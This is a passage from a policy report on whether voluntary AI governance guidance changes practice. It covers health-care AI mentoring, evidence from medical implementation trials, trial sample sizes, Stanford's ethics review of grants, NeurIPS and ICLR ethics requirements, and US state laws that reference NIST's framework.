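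San Ysidro Health wants to use AI to screen for diabetic retinopathy, which can destroy sight before the patient notices. About 12% of its patients have diabetes, and its screening rate is only 47%. An earlier attempt to use AI failed. "It wasn't the vendor, it was us," said Sonia Tucker, a vice-president there. She reported that the organisation now has rules for AI and data, though imperfect ones. Some of the change came between the two attempts, when staff worked on the culture and persuaded the chief executive, so the Partnership doesn't deserve all the credit.

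The Minneapolis centre planned to introduce a predictive tool, but the project was delayed. Its staff set up AI governance instead, according to the Partnership's notice for *Beyond the Hype*, a talk by two of the centre's nurses who support its records system. This order could be sensible, since a clinic that has agreed who approves a tool will handle the next one better. It could also be the pattern that Bromley and Powell described, in which an organisation adds procedures whose connection to any result is unclear. Whether anyone tests the next tool when it arrives will show which explanation is right.

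Mentors can't remove some other obstacles. North Country HealthCare has an outdated records system and serves areas with weak internet connections. Mentors can help it choose software that works despite both, but they can't improve the connections.

A rigorous independent evaluation of the network was under way when *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity* appeared, and it should provide better evidence than such anecdotes. In July 2026, the Duke Institute for Health Innovation (2026) still described a first cohort of five and was exploring next steps with a state office in North Carolina.

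### Counting members

The Partnership also runs a community of practice, a group whose members meet regularly to learn from one another's work. *Empowering US healthcare delivery organizations* describes two roles for such a group. It can spread expertise when the right practice is known but experts are scarce, as telestroke programmes do by giving rural hospitals access to stroke specialists. It can also pool experience when nobody knows the right practice yet, as medical societies do with national patient registries.

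Health care AI needs both mentoring in established methods and joint work on unsolved problems. Mentors can teach a method for testing a sepsis model, but there is no settled way to check notes drafted by AI, which two of the first five members chose to work on. The network can help them collect mistakes and compare remedies, but it has no proven answer to offer, so the comparison with telestroke is optimistic.

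Larger communities include the Coalition for Health AI, which co-wrote the Joint Commission's guidance and claims more than 1,500 member organisations, and HealthAI, an international body that promotes responsible AI in health. HealthAI planned case studies, guidelines and an online library for its community. Its *Community of Practice Members* lists organisations ranging from the Malaria Consortium to the Maasai Women Health Organization, and has three entries for PATH, a global health charity.

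Membership suggests that an organisation knows about the guidance and perhaps endorses it. It can't show that the organisation routinely applies the guidance, because joining usually takes only a form and an email address, and the organisations that join are likely to be those already interested. It would be more useful to compare the share of members that had tested their tools before joining with the share a year later, alongside the same figures for organisations that didn't join. None of these communities has published such a comparison.

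### What trials in medicine found

Medicine has studied the same problem for decades, because doctors also receive far more guidance than they follow. Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence, has combined the trials of several remedies. *Printed educational materials* (Giguère, Zomahoun and colleagues, 2020) covers guidelines, leaflets and articles that professionals receive but may not read. *Educational outreach visits* (O'Brien, Rogers and colleagues, 2007) covers trained visitors who meet clinicians at work. *Local opinion leaders* (Flodgren, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) covers respected colleagues who promote a practice. *Audit and feedback* (Ivers, Yogasingam and colleagues, 2025) covers measuring professionals' work and showing them the results.

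The figures below are gains in percentage points in how often professionals did what the guidance recommended, compared with a control group.

| Method | Median gain | Middle half of results |
|---|---|---|
| Printed materials | 4.0 | 1.0 to 9.0 |
| Outreach visits | 5.6 | 3.0 to 9.0 |
| Local opinion leaders | 10.8 | 3.5 to 14.6 |
| Audit and feedback | 2.7 | 0.0 to 8.6 |

A gain of four points means, for example, that doctors who had followed the advice for 50 of every 100 patients now follow it for 54. When Ivers and colleagues weighted the audit and feedback studies by size, the average gain was 6.2 points, which was higher than the median.

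These effects are modest but worth having when the method is cheap and the practice saves lives. Reading a document seems to change professional practice by a few points on average, and the experiment on ACM's code could only have detected a change several times larger.

The table is a poor basis for ranking the four methods because the trials covered different practices in different countries, and many combined several methods. The methods themselves may account for very little of the difference between 2.7 and 10.8. Opinion leaders may have done well partly because researchers used them where a practice had plenty of room to improve.

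These results may apply to AI guidance because mentoring networks use similar methods. Office hours resemble outreach visits, a respected informatics chief from another hospital could act as an opinion leader, and a yearly review of test reports would be audit and feedback. The trials also took place in the institutions that now have to check AI tools, and staff there had the same shortage of time.

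However, most of the trials measured a decision that one clinician makes many times a week, such as which drug to prescribe. A bias test needs records, an analyst and a manager's approval, so a persuaded doctor can't simply start doing it. Ivers and colleagues found that feedback worked better when it measured an individual's own practice than when it measured a team's or organisation's, and AI testing is organisational work. Outreach visits produced consistent gains in prescribing, but gains in other kinds of practice, which would include AI testing, varied widely, with a quarter of them above 16 percentage points.

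Guidance on AI is also vaguer and newer than the instructions the clinicians in the trials had, which were fairly clear and often backed by years of research. But an organisation has to be persuaded only once, and a standing procedure may last after the mentor leaves. It would be reasonable to expect a mentoring network to raise testing by between 0 and 15 points. A more precise estimate would require a trial.

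### A trial that could settle it

A network could run a trial to test whether mentoring raises the share of hospitals that check most of their models for bias. It would recruit hospitals, randomly assign mentors to half of them, and compare the two groups a year later. In the 2024 survey of American hospitals, 57% of those using predictive AI checked most of their models for bias. A rise to 67% would be a good result, close to the best median improvement in Cochrane's reviews.

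The number needed in each group is

n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the share that would test without mentoring and p₂ the share with it. The value a is 1.96, which keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5% if mentoring does nothing. The value b is 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The terms in square brackets measure how much the results would vary by luck. So

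n = 7.84 × (0.57 × 0.43 + 0.67 × 0.33) ÷ 0.10² = 7.84 × 0.4662 ÷ 0.01 ≈ 366.

The trial needs 366 hospitals in each group, or 732 in all. The sample size formula divides by the square of the expected difference between the groups, so halving that difference roughly quadruples the number of hospitals needed.

| Rise to detect | Hospitals in each group |
|---|---|
| 57% to 77% | 83 |
| 57% to 67% | 366 |
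| 57% to 61% | about 2,370 |

Detecting a rise of four points, the median for printed materials, would take about 4,700 hospitals. The American Hospital Association approached only about 4,200 for its 2023 survey, judging by the response rate.

Five organisations are far too few to show whether mentoring increases testing. If mentoring raises the share that test by ten points, a cohort of five would have, on average, half an extra organisation that tests. Even if all five mentored clinics tested most of their models and only three of five similar clinics did, this would be weak evidence, because a split at least that uneven would occur about 44% of the time if mentoring made no difference. The Practice Network would need 74 cohorts as large as its first to fill the mentored half of the trial. The 57% baseline may not apply to its members, because four of the five are clinics, which the hospital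 survey doesn't cover.

The formula assumes that each hospital decides independently, and many don't. If a system's head office sets the policy for four hospitals, they may provide little more information than one. To correct for this, statisticians multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of hospitals in a system and r is how similar their decisions are, from 0 to 1. With four hospitals and an r of 0.5, the multiplier is 2.5 and the trial needs 915 hospitals in each group. The network would also have to assign all the hospitals in a system to the same group, since they would share what the mentor taught them.

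A trial would need fewer hospitals if it used a more detailed measure. A yes-or-no question about whether a hospital tests most of its tools would miss a rise from 10% to 45%. Researchers could instead record the share of tools with a dated test report. If that share varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 35 points, which is a guess, detecting a ten-point gain takes about 193 hospitals in each group. Also measuring every hospital before the trial could cut this to about 99 in each group, provided that hospitals' early and later results have a correlation of 0.7. Around 200 hospitals is a large trial, but several networks could run it together.

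Reviewers should collect the reports themselves, without knowing which hospitals had mentors. Mentored hospitals also learn how to give good survey answers, which would look like progress in self-reports.

If more hospitals apply than the network can take, it can fairly draw lots for places and admit the rest a year later. Some of the waiting hospitals will download the Partnership's free guides, which would shrink the difference between the groups. That is acceptable, because the trial would then measure what a mentor adds to the guides.

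Until somebody runs such a trial, small cohorts are still useful for finding out what goes wrong in the work and how much staff time it takes. The Practice Network could record how many staff hours each member spent on each of the eight decisions and how many hours a mentor saved. Five careful records of that kind would help the next clinic plan its budget, which most published frameworks for AI in health care do not do.

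## What happens when funders and conferences make ethics review a condition?

Mentoring networks and voluntary certificates reach only the institutions that apply for them. A funder can reach the others with a mandate, a condition that researchers must meet to receive or keep a grant. A conference can refuse to consider papers from authors who skip a required step. These conditions get nearly everyone to write something about the risks of their research, but it is harder to show that they change the research itself. Whether they do seems to depend on how early the review comes and whether anybody checks afterwards.

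### Why conditions bring in reluctant researchers, and boilerplate with them

Many AI projects never go through ethics review. American universities have institutional review boards (IRBs), committees that approve research on people, but federal rules bar them from considering "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". An IRB can protect the volunteers who test a stress sensor, but it can't consider how employers might later use it. Many IRBs decline to review projects that only train a model on existing data.

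Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* attaches its review to grant money, which researchers need whether or not they care about ethics. One reason it gives is that voluntary ethics advice would mostly attract people who already worry about the subject.

Researchers who do an ethics review only because it is required have little reason to do more than the minimum. Reviewers can also only check a condition against something they can see, which is usually a document. In the payoff model used earlier, a compulsory statement raises p, the chance of exposure, to almost 1 for researchers who write nothing, but hardly raises it for those who write an empty paragraph. The easiest response is to copy last year's statement. Ethics review of research on people has the same problem. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019), in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, argue that ethics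 approval has become a "tick box" exercise for some researchers.

### Stanford holds the money until researchers answer

*ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the first year of Stanford's Ethics and Society Review, which began in 2020. Anyone applying for a grant from the university's AI institute had to submit a statement, usually about a page long, on the project's risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. Applicants also had to set out principles for reducing those risks and explain how their design applied them. The organisers added this second requirement because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

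The institute judged scientific merit first and sent the ethics panel only the proposals it wanted to fund. At least two faculty members read each proposal, one from a nearby field and one from a different discipline, and privately rated their concern from 1 to 5. The panel met to discuss the most worrying proposals and decided which teams had to respond before it would recommend releasing the money. It could recommend refusing a grant, but the institute made the final decision.

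One team was building AI tutors and planned to reward the software for keeping students engaged over the long term. The panel pointed out that the software could earn the most reward by concentrating on students who were likely to stay anyway and neglecting poorer students, who drop out more often. The team promised to test the system with diverse groups and to work with experts on educational equity throughout the project.

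The ESR reviewed 41 proposals that year and sent back 16 (39%): all six for large grants and ten of the 35 for small "seed" grants (29%). Three of the seed teams went through more than one round. The ESR eventually supported all 41, so it never had to withhold money. Fear of embarrassment may have mattered as much as the threat of losing funding. One engineer said his team spent two hours thinking up bad uses of their technology because they did not want the panel to catch them missing an obvious harm.

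### How much the 58% shows

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the seed grants and got answers from 23 of the 35 projects. Of those who replied, 58% (95% confidence interval 37% to 77%) said the process had influenced the design of their project, and all (87% to 100%) said they would submit to it again. These intervals match a sample of 26 people, 15 of whom reported an influence.

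The researchers' answer was unanimous, but they differed on whether they would go through the review again voluntarily. Among those whose projects had passed without a request for changes, 37% would repeat it only if they had to, so a voluntary service would lose them. All of those whose proposals the panel had sent back would do it voluntarily, perhaps because they had had a real conversation, while the others had only written a page and received comments.

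Interviews with 16 grantees provide a stricter test, because naming a change is harder than agreeing that there was one. Four named a concrete change, which was significant for two of them. One team studying well-being in buildings was considering making privacy its main research question. Six others thought it was too early in their projects to tell but expected some effect. Five saw no change, and one said the panel's concerns came too late because the team had already collected its data.

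The study had no control group and did not measure researchers' views beforehand. Everyone in the survey had just received a grant, and a few had applied partly because the programme included an ethics review. If the 12 projects that did not answer were all unaffected, the share reporting an influence would fall to about 38%. But the survey also left out the six large grants, all of which the panel had sent back, so it may have missed some of the biggest effects. Stanford can also staff a panel with philosophers, anthropologists and medical ethicists, which many universities can't. The results are good evidence that researchers will tolerate such a condition, but weaker evidence of how often it improves a project. A funder that could review only half its proposals could choose them at random and have outsiders compare the reviewed and unreviewed designs a year later.

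### Five years of commitments

Stanford HAI (2024) reported in a letter to the National Science Foundation that, by November 2024, the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, covering more than $67 million in AI research funding. Bias came up in 80% of projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%.

In the first year, researchers complained that the ESR's prompt was too vague, so the staff wrote a template with common concerns and questions, such as whose interests a project leaves out. The template probably helps people who have never thought about these matters, but it makes the statement easier to fill in mechanically, a risk that one researcher had raised in the first round of interviews. When four out of five projects raise bias, the panel learns very little from a mention of it and more from what the team commits to do.

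Some researchers went beyond the requirement. A team designing software to predict whether new chemicals are toxic realised somebody could use it to find poisons. The panel asked for stronger safeguards than the team had proposed. After consulting policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, the researchers concluded that existing guidance was inadequate and asked the ESR for more help. In response, the ESR developed a framework on the misuse of AI in biomedicine. The programme's staff chose this example, so it shows the process at its best.

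The original plan was to re-examine each project every year through its grant report. The 2024 letter gives the numbers of proposals, people and risks, but not how many of the promised mitigations researchers carried out. Some of these promises would be easy to check. The team behind the stress sensor promised to explain the sensor's privacy features in every paper from the project, and a research assistant could read those papers in an afternoon.

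The other difficulty is the reviewers' workload. The main worry in *Looking Beyond the IRB* (Waeiss, Levi and colleagues, 2025), an editorial mostly by leaders of the ESR, is that such a process could shrink to a "perfunctory 'ethics checklist'" as it grows. With two readers each, 160 proposals take at least 320 readings over about five years. A leading AI conference would need about 19,000 readings to do the same for one year's submissions.

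### NeurIPS tried a compulsory statement and dropped it

The NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems) conference received more than 9,400 full papers in 2020. That year it required every author to include a section on the broader impact of their work, covering both positive and negative outcomes. Authors whose work was purely theoretical could write that the section did not apply.

*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) points out that the conference's rules on enforcement contradicted each other. The FAQ ruled out rejecting a paper solely for its statement, while the call for papers warned that submissions might be rejected on ethical grounds. The paper also cites a survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted that year. Most spent less than two hours on the statement, and the respondents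 saw it as a burden.

Ethics advisers looked at very few papers. Reviewers could flag any submission, but the organisers sent the advisers only flagged papers with strong technical reviews. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) puts the number at 13. The conference rejected four of these and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact section or removed problematic datasets. In practice, nearly everyone else only had to include an impact section.

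*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. They averaged 169 words, with a median of 138, about one short paragraph. Some authors wrote only "Not applicable". The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, including 25% of theory papers and 2% of applications papers. On average, a statement used words related to "positive" 4.6 times and words related to "negative" 3.6 times. Describing a serious harm gives reviewers a reason to object and brings the author no benefit.

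Three-quarters of theory papers included some discussion of impact, even though the conference had told their authors they could skip the requirement.

In 2021 the NeurIPS organisers replaced the compulsory section with a checklist. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. One question was whether the paper discussed potential negative impacts on society, and authors could answer "no". For *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues then searched the accepted papers for such discussion.

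| | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Separate section required | Discussion encouraged, checklist required |
| Space | Outside the 8-page limit | Inside a 9-page limit |
| Accepted papers that discussed impact | 90% | 33% |
| Median length | 138 words | 113 words |

The drop from 90% to 33% is the clearest measure of how many authors write about impact only because they have to, but it is probably somewhat too large. Liu and colleagues found discussions by searching for phrases such as "societal impact". They then read 12 of the 1,566 papers without those phrases and found no discussions they had missed. With a sample that small, up to about 22% of those papers could still contain one, which would raise the 2021 figure to 48%. The organisers also made the discussion share space with the results in 2021, which may explain part of the drop.

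The remaining statements were no longer than before, so it isn't clear that the authors who stopped were those with least to say. The statements also often weren't very searching. Liu and colleagues read a random sample of 231. Although the 2021 instructions asked about harms, 36% of the statements discussed benefits, and some discussed only benefits. In 14%, authors blamed possible harm on malicious users. Many left the problem to practitioners, who should take "care", or to future research. Only 26 statements (11%) proposed a way to reduce a harm, and in five (2.2%) the authors had put one in place. The research was over by then, so most authors could do little beyond writing about harms.

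*Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) found that AI music researchers often leave out the ethics statement or write one that doesn't engage with the ethics of their work. It also argues that checklists teach researchers to see ethics statements as bureaucracy.

### What conferences ask for now

The 2021 arrangement remains largely in place. Under the current NeurIPS handbook (2026), authors must complete the checklist but need no separate impact section, and any discussion of impact must fit within the page limit. NeurIPS rejects papers without review if they omit the checklist, according to its checklist guidelines. ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers for the main language-technology conferences, makes its ethics section optional and doesn't count it towards the page limit.

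NeurIPS also has a code of ethics, and it can penalize violations by revoking a paper's publication and informing the authors' employers. It reserves the right to investigate at any time, but in practice it relies on people reporting violations to a hotline.

Checking the answers is difficult. In Wielinga's bachelor's thesis, *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Classify Scientific Papers* (2026), five people filled in the checklist for about 80 papers from NeurIPS 2024. They agreed less on subjective items such as broader impacts than on factual ones. Wielinga also had an AI model answer the same questions, and it matched the human answers on broader impacts only about 65% of the time. It often marked "no" because a paper had no section with that heading, so a conference that automated the check this way would reward authors for adding a heading.

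### After a reviewer raises an ethical problem

A reviewer's objection to a particular paper is a stronger intervention than a blank form. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, tracked such objections at ICLR, another leading AI conference, which publishes every submission and its reviews. ICLR reviewers tick a box to flag a paper for ethics review, and the number of flagged papers rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026.

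Of the 2,498 flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. Nishi and colleagues searched for later versions published elsewhere, confirmed 446 by reading each alongside the original, and compared the part that the reviewer had objected to in both versions.

| Change in the later version | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None that related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
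| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

In some of the 76 papers with real changes, the authors had obtained consent, removed identifying details or added safety tests. The team also read the full review histories of 25 cases and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the paper was rejected. The next conference has different reviewers, who may never learn of the objection. The team invited 25 researchers to an interview, but only three accepted. One called review closer to a "coin flip" than a reason to change the research.

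The 83% figure for papers with no real change probably makes the authors look less responsive than they were. Usually only one of three to five reviewers had raised the concern, and some of those reviewers will have been wrong. In six of the 25 cases, the authors were already doing what the reviewer wanted. Many objections also ask only for more text. Liu and colleagues examined 96 ethics reviews from NeurIPS 2021, of which 51% recommended identifying or discussing a problem and 27% recommended steps to reduce it. If an ICLR reviewer wanted only a paragraph on misuse, an author who added one had done everything asked.

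The data may miss some of the flag's effect, because the 446 can't include any projects that authors abandoned in response to it. But without a comparison group of unflagged papers, it's also unclear how many of the 76 would have changed anyway.

Nishi and colleagues recommend that conferences require authors to confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit a paper. An independent ethics reviewer could then check whether the problem remains. This seems worth trying because it would take authors only a few lines and would remove the main advantage of waiting for new reviewers. Authors could lie, but someone could catch them if the conference publishes its reviews. Nishi and colleagues also suggest an ethics check before the full paper, while authors can still change the data collection and experiments, similar to what Stanford does with grants.

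### Two older mandates with a compliance record

Nobody knows how many researchers keep the promises they make in an ethics review, but outsiders have measured compliance with some older mandates. A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on a public registry within a year of completion, and it allows fines of more than $10,000 a day. *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) found that, of 4,209 trials due to report, 41% had results posted on time and 64% had results posted at all. The rate was not improving, and the researchers thought this was probably because regulators did not enforce the law.

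The threat of sanctions visibly improved compliance with another rule. Since 2008, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, has required its grantees to put their papers in a free public archive. Many didn't, so the agency announced that it would delay their next grant payments. *NIH Sees Surge in Open-Access Manuscripts* (Van Noorden, 2013) reported that deposits rose from about 5,100 a month in 2011–12 to more than 10,000 in May 2013, shortly before the penalty took effect. Part of that increase must have come from researchers clearing a backlog, so compliance itself did not double.

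The trial law has a registry and, on paper, penalties, yet fewer than half of sponsors reported on time. The archive rule did better once the funder linked a missing paper to a particular person's next payment. An ethics mandate has neither a registry nor a link to payment unless somebody lists the promised safeguards and asks about them before paying the next instalment.

The comparison has limits, because a clerk can check whether a paper is in an archive, but judging whether a dataset represents poorer patients takes expertise. Even full compliance might not help anyone. Waeiss and colleagues note that there is still no strong evidence that complying with IRBs protects research participants, although universities have complied with them for decades.

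### What the large public funders require

The European Union has the most developed checks. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes the procedure in the EU research programme that ran until 2020. All applicants assessed their own proposals with an ethics checklist. Proposals in line for funding could then go to two or more independent experts for screening, even if the applicant had ticked nothing, and serious or complex cases went on to a fuller assessment. Horizon Europe, the programme that followed, kept the self-assessment and added a section on AI.

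British and American funders have concentrated instead on the use of AI in the grant process. In September 2024 UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public funder, published a policy on using generative AI to write and assess applications. Since September 2025 the NIH has refused to consider applications that AI has substantially written. These rules don't cover what a funded AI system might do to people. For that, American funders depend mostly on IRBs, which can't consider effects on society.

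The National Science Foundation asked for advice on this gap in 2024. Its applicants already describe how their work could benefit society. Stanford HAI recommended in a letter that they also describe how it could do harm, and that reviewers judge the answer. This would reach far more researchers than Stanford's own programme, but a question added to a long form, with no panel to discuss the answer, would be much like the NeurIPS statement of 2020.

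The European Research Council, which funds basic research under the EU's programme, goes further with its most complex projects. According to Waeiss and colleagues, the safeguards that researchers on these projects promise become part of the grant contract. Breaking such a promise is then a breach of contract, which the funder can act on without a new rule.

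## What happens when laws refer to voluntary guidance?

A legislature can give a voluntary framework legal weight for every company in its territory, whereas a grant contract binds only the researchers who sign it. Since 2024, several American states have done this through regulatory referencing, in which a law names NIST's AI framework or refers to AI standards in general. A state can require organisations to run a programme that takes the framework into account, require them to disclose how they use it, or give legal protection to those that follow it. Courts can also treat a framework as evidence of reasonable care without any statute. The strictest of these state laws lasted two years and was never enforced normally, and it is still unclear how much the others change what organisations do.

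### Colorado's duty and its replacement

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required organisations that used "high-risk" AI in important decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a loan, to run a programme to find and reduce the risk of discrimination. The programme had to be "reasonable considering" the latest version of NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 (an international standard for managing AI) or a comparable framework. Whether it was reasonable also depended on the organisation's size, the kind of system, and the sensitivity and volume of the data.

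So NIST's framework was a benchmark, and an organisation that departed from it could still argue that its programme was reasonable for its size. The legislators themselves set the firmer duties, which were a yearly impact assessment of each system and a yearly review to make sure that it was not discriminating.

The act also contained an affirmative defence. A company could escape liability by proving that it had discovered and cured its own violation and otherwise complied with both NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or with an equivalent. The defence applied only in actions brought by the state's attorney general.

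The legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 after criticism from industry. A federal court then blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*), and in May the governor signed a replacement. Senate majority leader Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the replacement, called the old law "pretty aggressive" (CBS News, 2026, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*).

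The signed text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) does not mention NIST, ISO or any risk management framework, although commentators have disagreed about whether the reference to NIST survived. The act imposes no duty to run a risk programme, and complying with the act is expressly "not a defense" to breaking any other law.

The new law focuses on what organisations tell people. Developers must give their customers a description of a system's intended uses, training data and known limitations. An organisation that uses the system to turn somebody down must explain the system's role within 30 days and, where commercially reasonable, offer a human review. A company that had worked through NIST's framework would already have much of this information, but it would get no legal credit for the rest of its work.

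The new law would change little for the sepsis hospital. Most of it does not apply to health care providers in Colorado, except in employment decisions. The hospital would have to give patients a general notice that it uses advanced technologies and explain any use of AI to decide who qualifies for financial help. State discrimination law would still apply, so the hospital's lawyers would still have that reason to want a bias test.

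Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that the new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the retreat to worries about overregulation, also reflected in the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws. An organisation that adopted NIST's framework only because of the 2024 act no longer has that reason to use it.

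### How a Texas company would use its defence

The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits a short list of mostly intentional acts, such as deploying an AI system with intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group. Only the attorney general can enforce it, except that licensing agencies can impose additional sanctions.

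Suppose a staffing agency in Dallas uses a generative AI tool to rank job applicants, and a branch manager secretly instructs it to rank anyone over 50 last. The agency finds the instruction during its annual review of AI tools, which follows NIST's *Generative AI Profile*, a companion to NIST's main framework that covers systems that produce text and images. The agency deletes the instruction, disciplines the manager and files a dated report.

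Some months later, a rejected applicant complains through the attorney general's website. The attorney general can now demand documents from the agency, including the measures it uses to evaluate the tool and a description of how it monitors the tool. If the documents show a violation, the attorney general must notify the agency in writing and wait 60 days. The attorney general cannot sue if the agency fixes the violation in that time, documents the fix and changes its policies.

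If a court considers the violation incurable, perhaps because the jobs have gone to other people, the penalty is between $80,000 and $200,000. To use the defence, the agency would then have to show that it discovered the violation through an internal review and that it "substantially complies" with the NIST profile or another recognised framework. If the court agrees, the agency "may not be found liable".

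NIST's framework matters less here than summaries suggest. The statute protects companies that discover their own violations, and it lists four ways of discovering them: feedback from others, testing, following state agencies' guidelines, and internal review. Only internal review requires a framework. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* interprets the provision the same way, but Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?*, a post for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, describes an affirmative defence for companies that comply with NIST's framework. If the agency had found the instruction by testing the tool, or because an applicant had complained to it directly, it would not need the framework. A company with an exemplary NIST programme that missed the violation gets no protection from this provision.

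Unlike Colorado's 2024 act, the statute requires the company to discover the violation but, in that provision, not to cure it. Read literally, it would protect an agency that found the instruction and left it in place, though a court might well refuse to read it that way. The statute also does not define substantial compliance. NIST's framework is a set of optional practices, not a checklist, so a judge would have to decide how much of it a company must follow.

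The defence is a weak financial incentive for most companies. If the agency has a 1% chance each year of being sued over one incurable violation at the maximum penalty, the defence is worth 0.01 × $200,000 = $2,000 a year, which would not pay for a week or two of an analyst's time. Penalties for a continuing violation can reach $40,000 a day, so 100 days of it could add $4 million and raise the value of the defence to $42,000 a year. That substantially raises B in the payoff model used earlier, but only for companies with a serious chance of a long violation.

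The Texas defence is almost no use to the sepsis hospital. If its model misses more Black patients than white ones and nobody intended that, the hospital has not broken this law, because a difference in results is "not sufficient by itself" to show intent. Because the hospital needs no defence, the offer of one gives it no reason to look for the gap.

### Disclosure in California and New York, and a narrow duty in Montana

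The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping somebody make a biological weapon. The requirement applies to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" incorporating national standards, international standards and industry best practices, but the law names no particular standard.

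That wording requires little. The Governor of California (2025) summarised the duty as describing how the company "has incorporated" standards, but a developer could apparently comply with the text by explaining that it uses few of them.

Other parts of the law are much stronger. A developer must comply with its published framework and must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it does. If it makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. The law also protects certain employees who report violations. The ethics worker who left a company for fear of having to blow the whistle did not have this protection.

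These rules should make company disclosures better evidence of what companies do. In the earlier equation for disclosure, compulsory publication raises *r*, the share of companies with a practice that report it, and the ban on misleading statements should lower *f*, the share that claim a practice they don't have. However, a company that must keep its promises has a reason to promise less. Researchers could check this by comparing successive versions of each framework, which the law requires companies to publish.

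California's law is also evidence that voluntary practice can shape legislation. The legislature found that the major developers had already made publishing such frameworks "an industry best practice", but that their reporting was not consistent or sufficient. The law made the leading companies' practice a minimum requirement for all of them.

New York followed California closely. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The text published by the New York State Senate requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle incorporating standards. The law firm Cooley notes that the amendments removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and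 $3 million for later ones.

Montana's law is closer to Colorado's original approach, but much narrower. According to Fryc, it requires organisations that use AI in critical infrastructure to have a risk management framework that considers external standards. The law would probably cover a power company, but it would not cover a staffing agency.

| Law | What it does with outside frameworks | Status |
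|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 | Requires a risk programme that is reasonable in light of them, and offers a defence | Court blocked enforcement in April 2026; replaced |
| Colorado, 2026 | Nothing | Due to start 1 January 2027 |
| Texas | Protects companies that find their own violations, in one case only if they follow a framework | In force since January 2026 |
| California | Requires large developers to publish how they approach them | In force since January 2026 |
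| New York | Requires large developers to describe in detail how they handle them | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Montana | Requires a risk framework that considers them, for critical infrastructure | Enacted in 2025 |

### Reasonable care without a statute

A person who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. American courts have long let juries consider industry standards in deciding what reasonable care was. Fryc quotes a federal court in Florida, which held in a case against a cruise line that advisory guidelines, "while not conclusive, are admissible as bearing on the standard of care".

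Suppose a patient dies after the hospital's model fails to flag her sepsis, and her family sues. Their lawyer could show the jury that NIST's framework advises organisations to test a system under conditions similar to those in which they will use it, and that the hospital had not done so. The hospital could reply that the framework is voluntary and that few hospitals of its size follow it. The jury would weigh both arguments. If the hospital had tested the model, it could cite the framework in its own defence.

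This route reaches organisations that no AI statute covers, and the patient does not have to wait for an attorney general to act. But it is slow and unpredictable, and Fryc overstates how far it has gone. He writes that courts are "already using" guidance like NIST's AI framework to define the standard of care, but the decisions he cites for this concern older standards and other products. They make it likely that a judge would admit NIST's framework as evidence, though they do not show that any judge has done so.

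A defective product can also make its maker liable without proof of negligence. Most states admit industry standards as evidence in these cases too, but a minority do not. Courts have tended to treat following standards as a sign of good faith when deciding whether to award punitive damages. Fryc lists exceptions, such as when a manufacturer met the standard but knew of a remaining danger and neither warned people nor fixed it.

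That exception gives hospitals a reason not to test their models. If a hospital finds a 20-point gap and does nothing, the test result becomes strong evidence against it, so its lawyers may advise against testing unless it is prepared to act on the result. Texas partly offsets this problem with a defence that rewards finding problems, but the defence applies only to the state's own AI law, not to negligence suits.

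### The European Union commissions its standards

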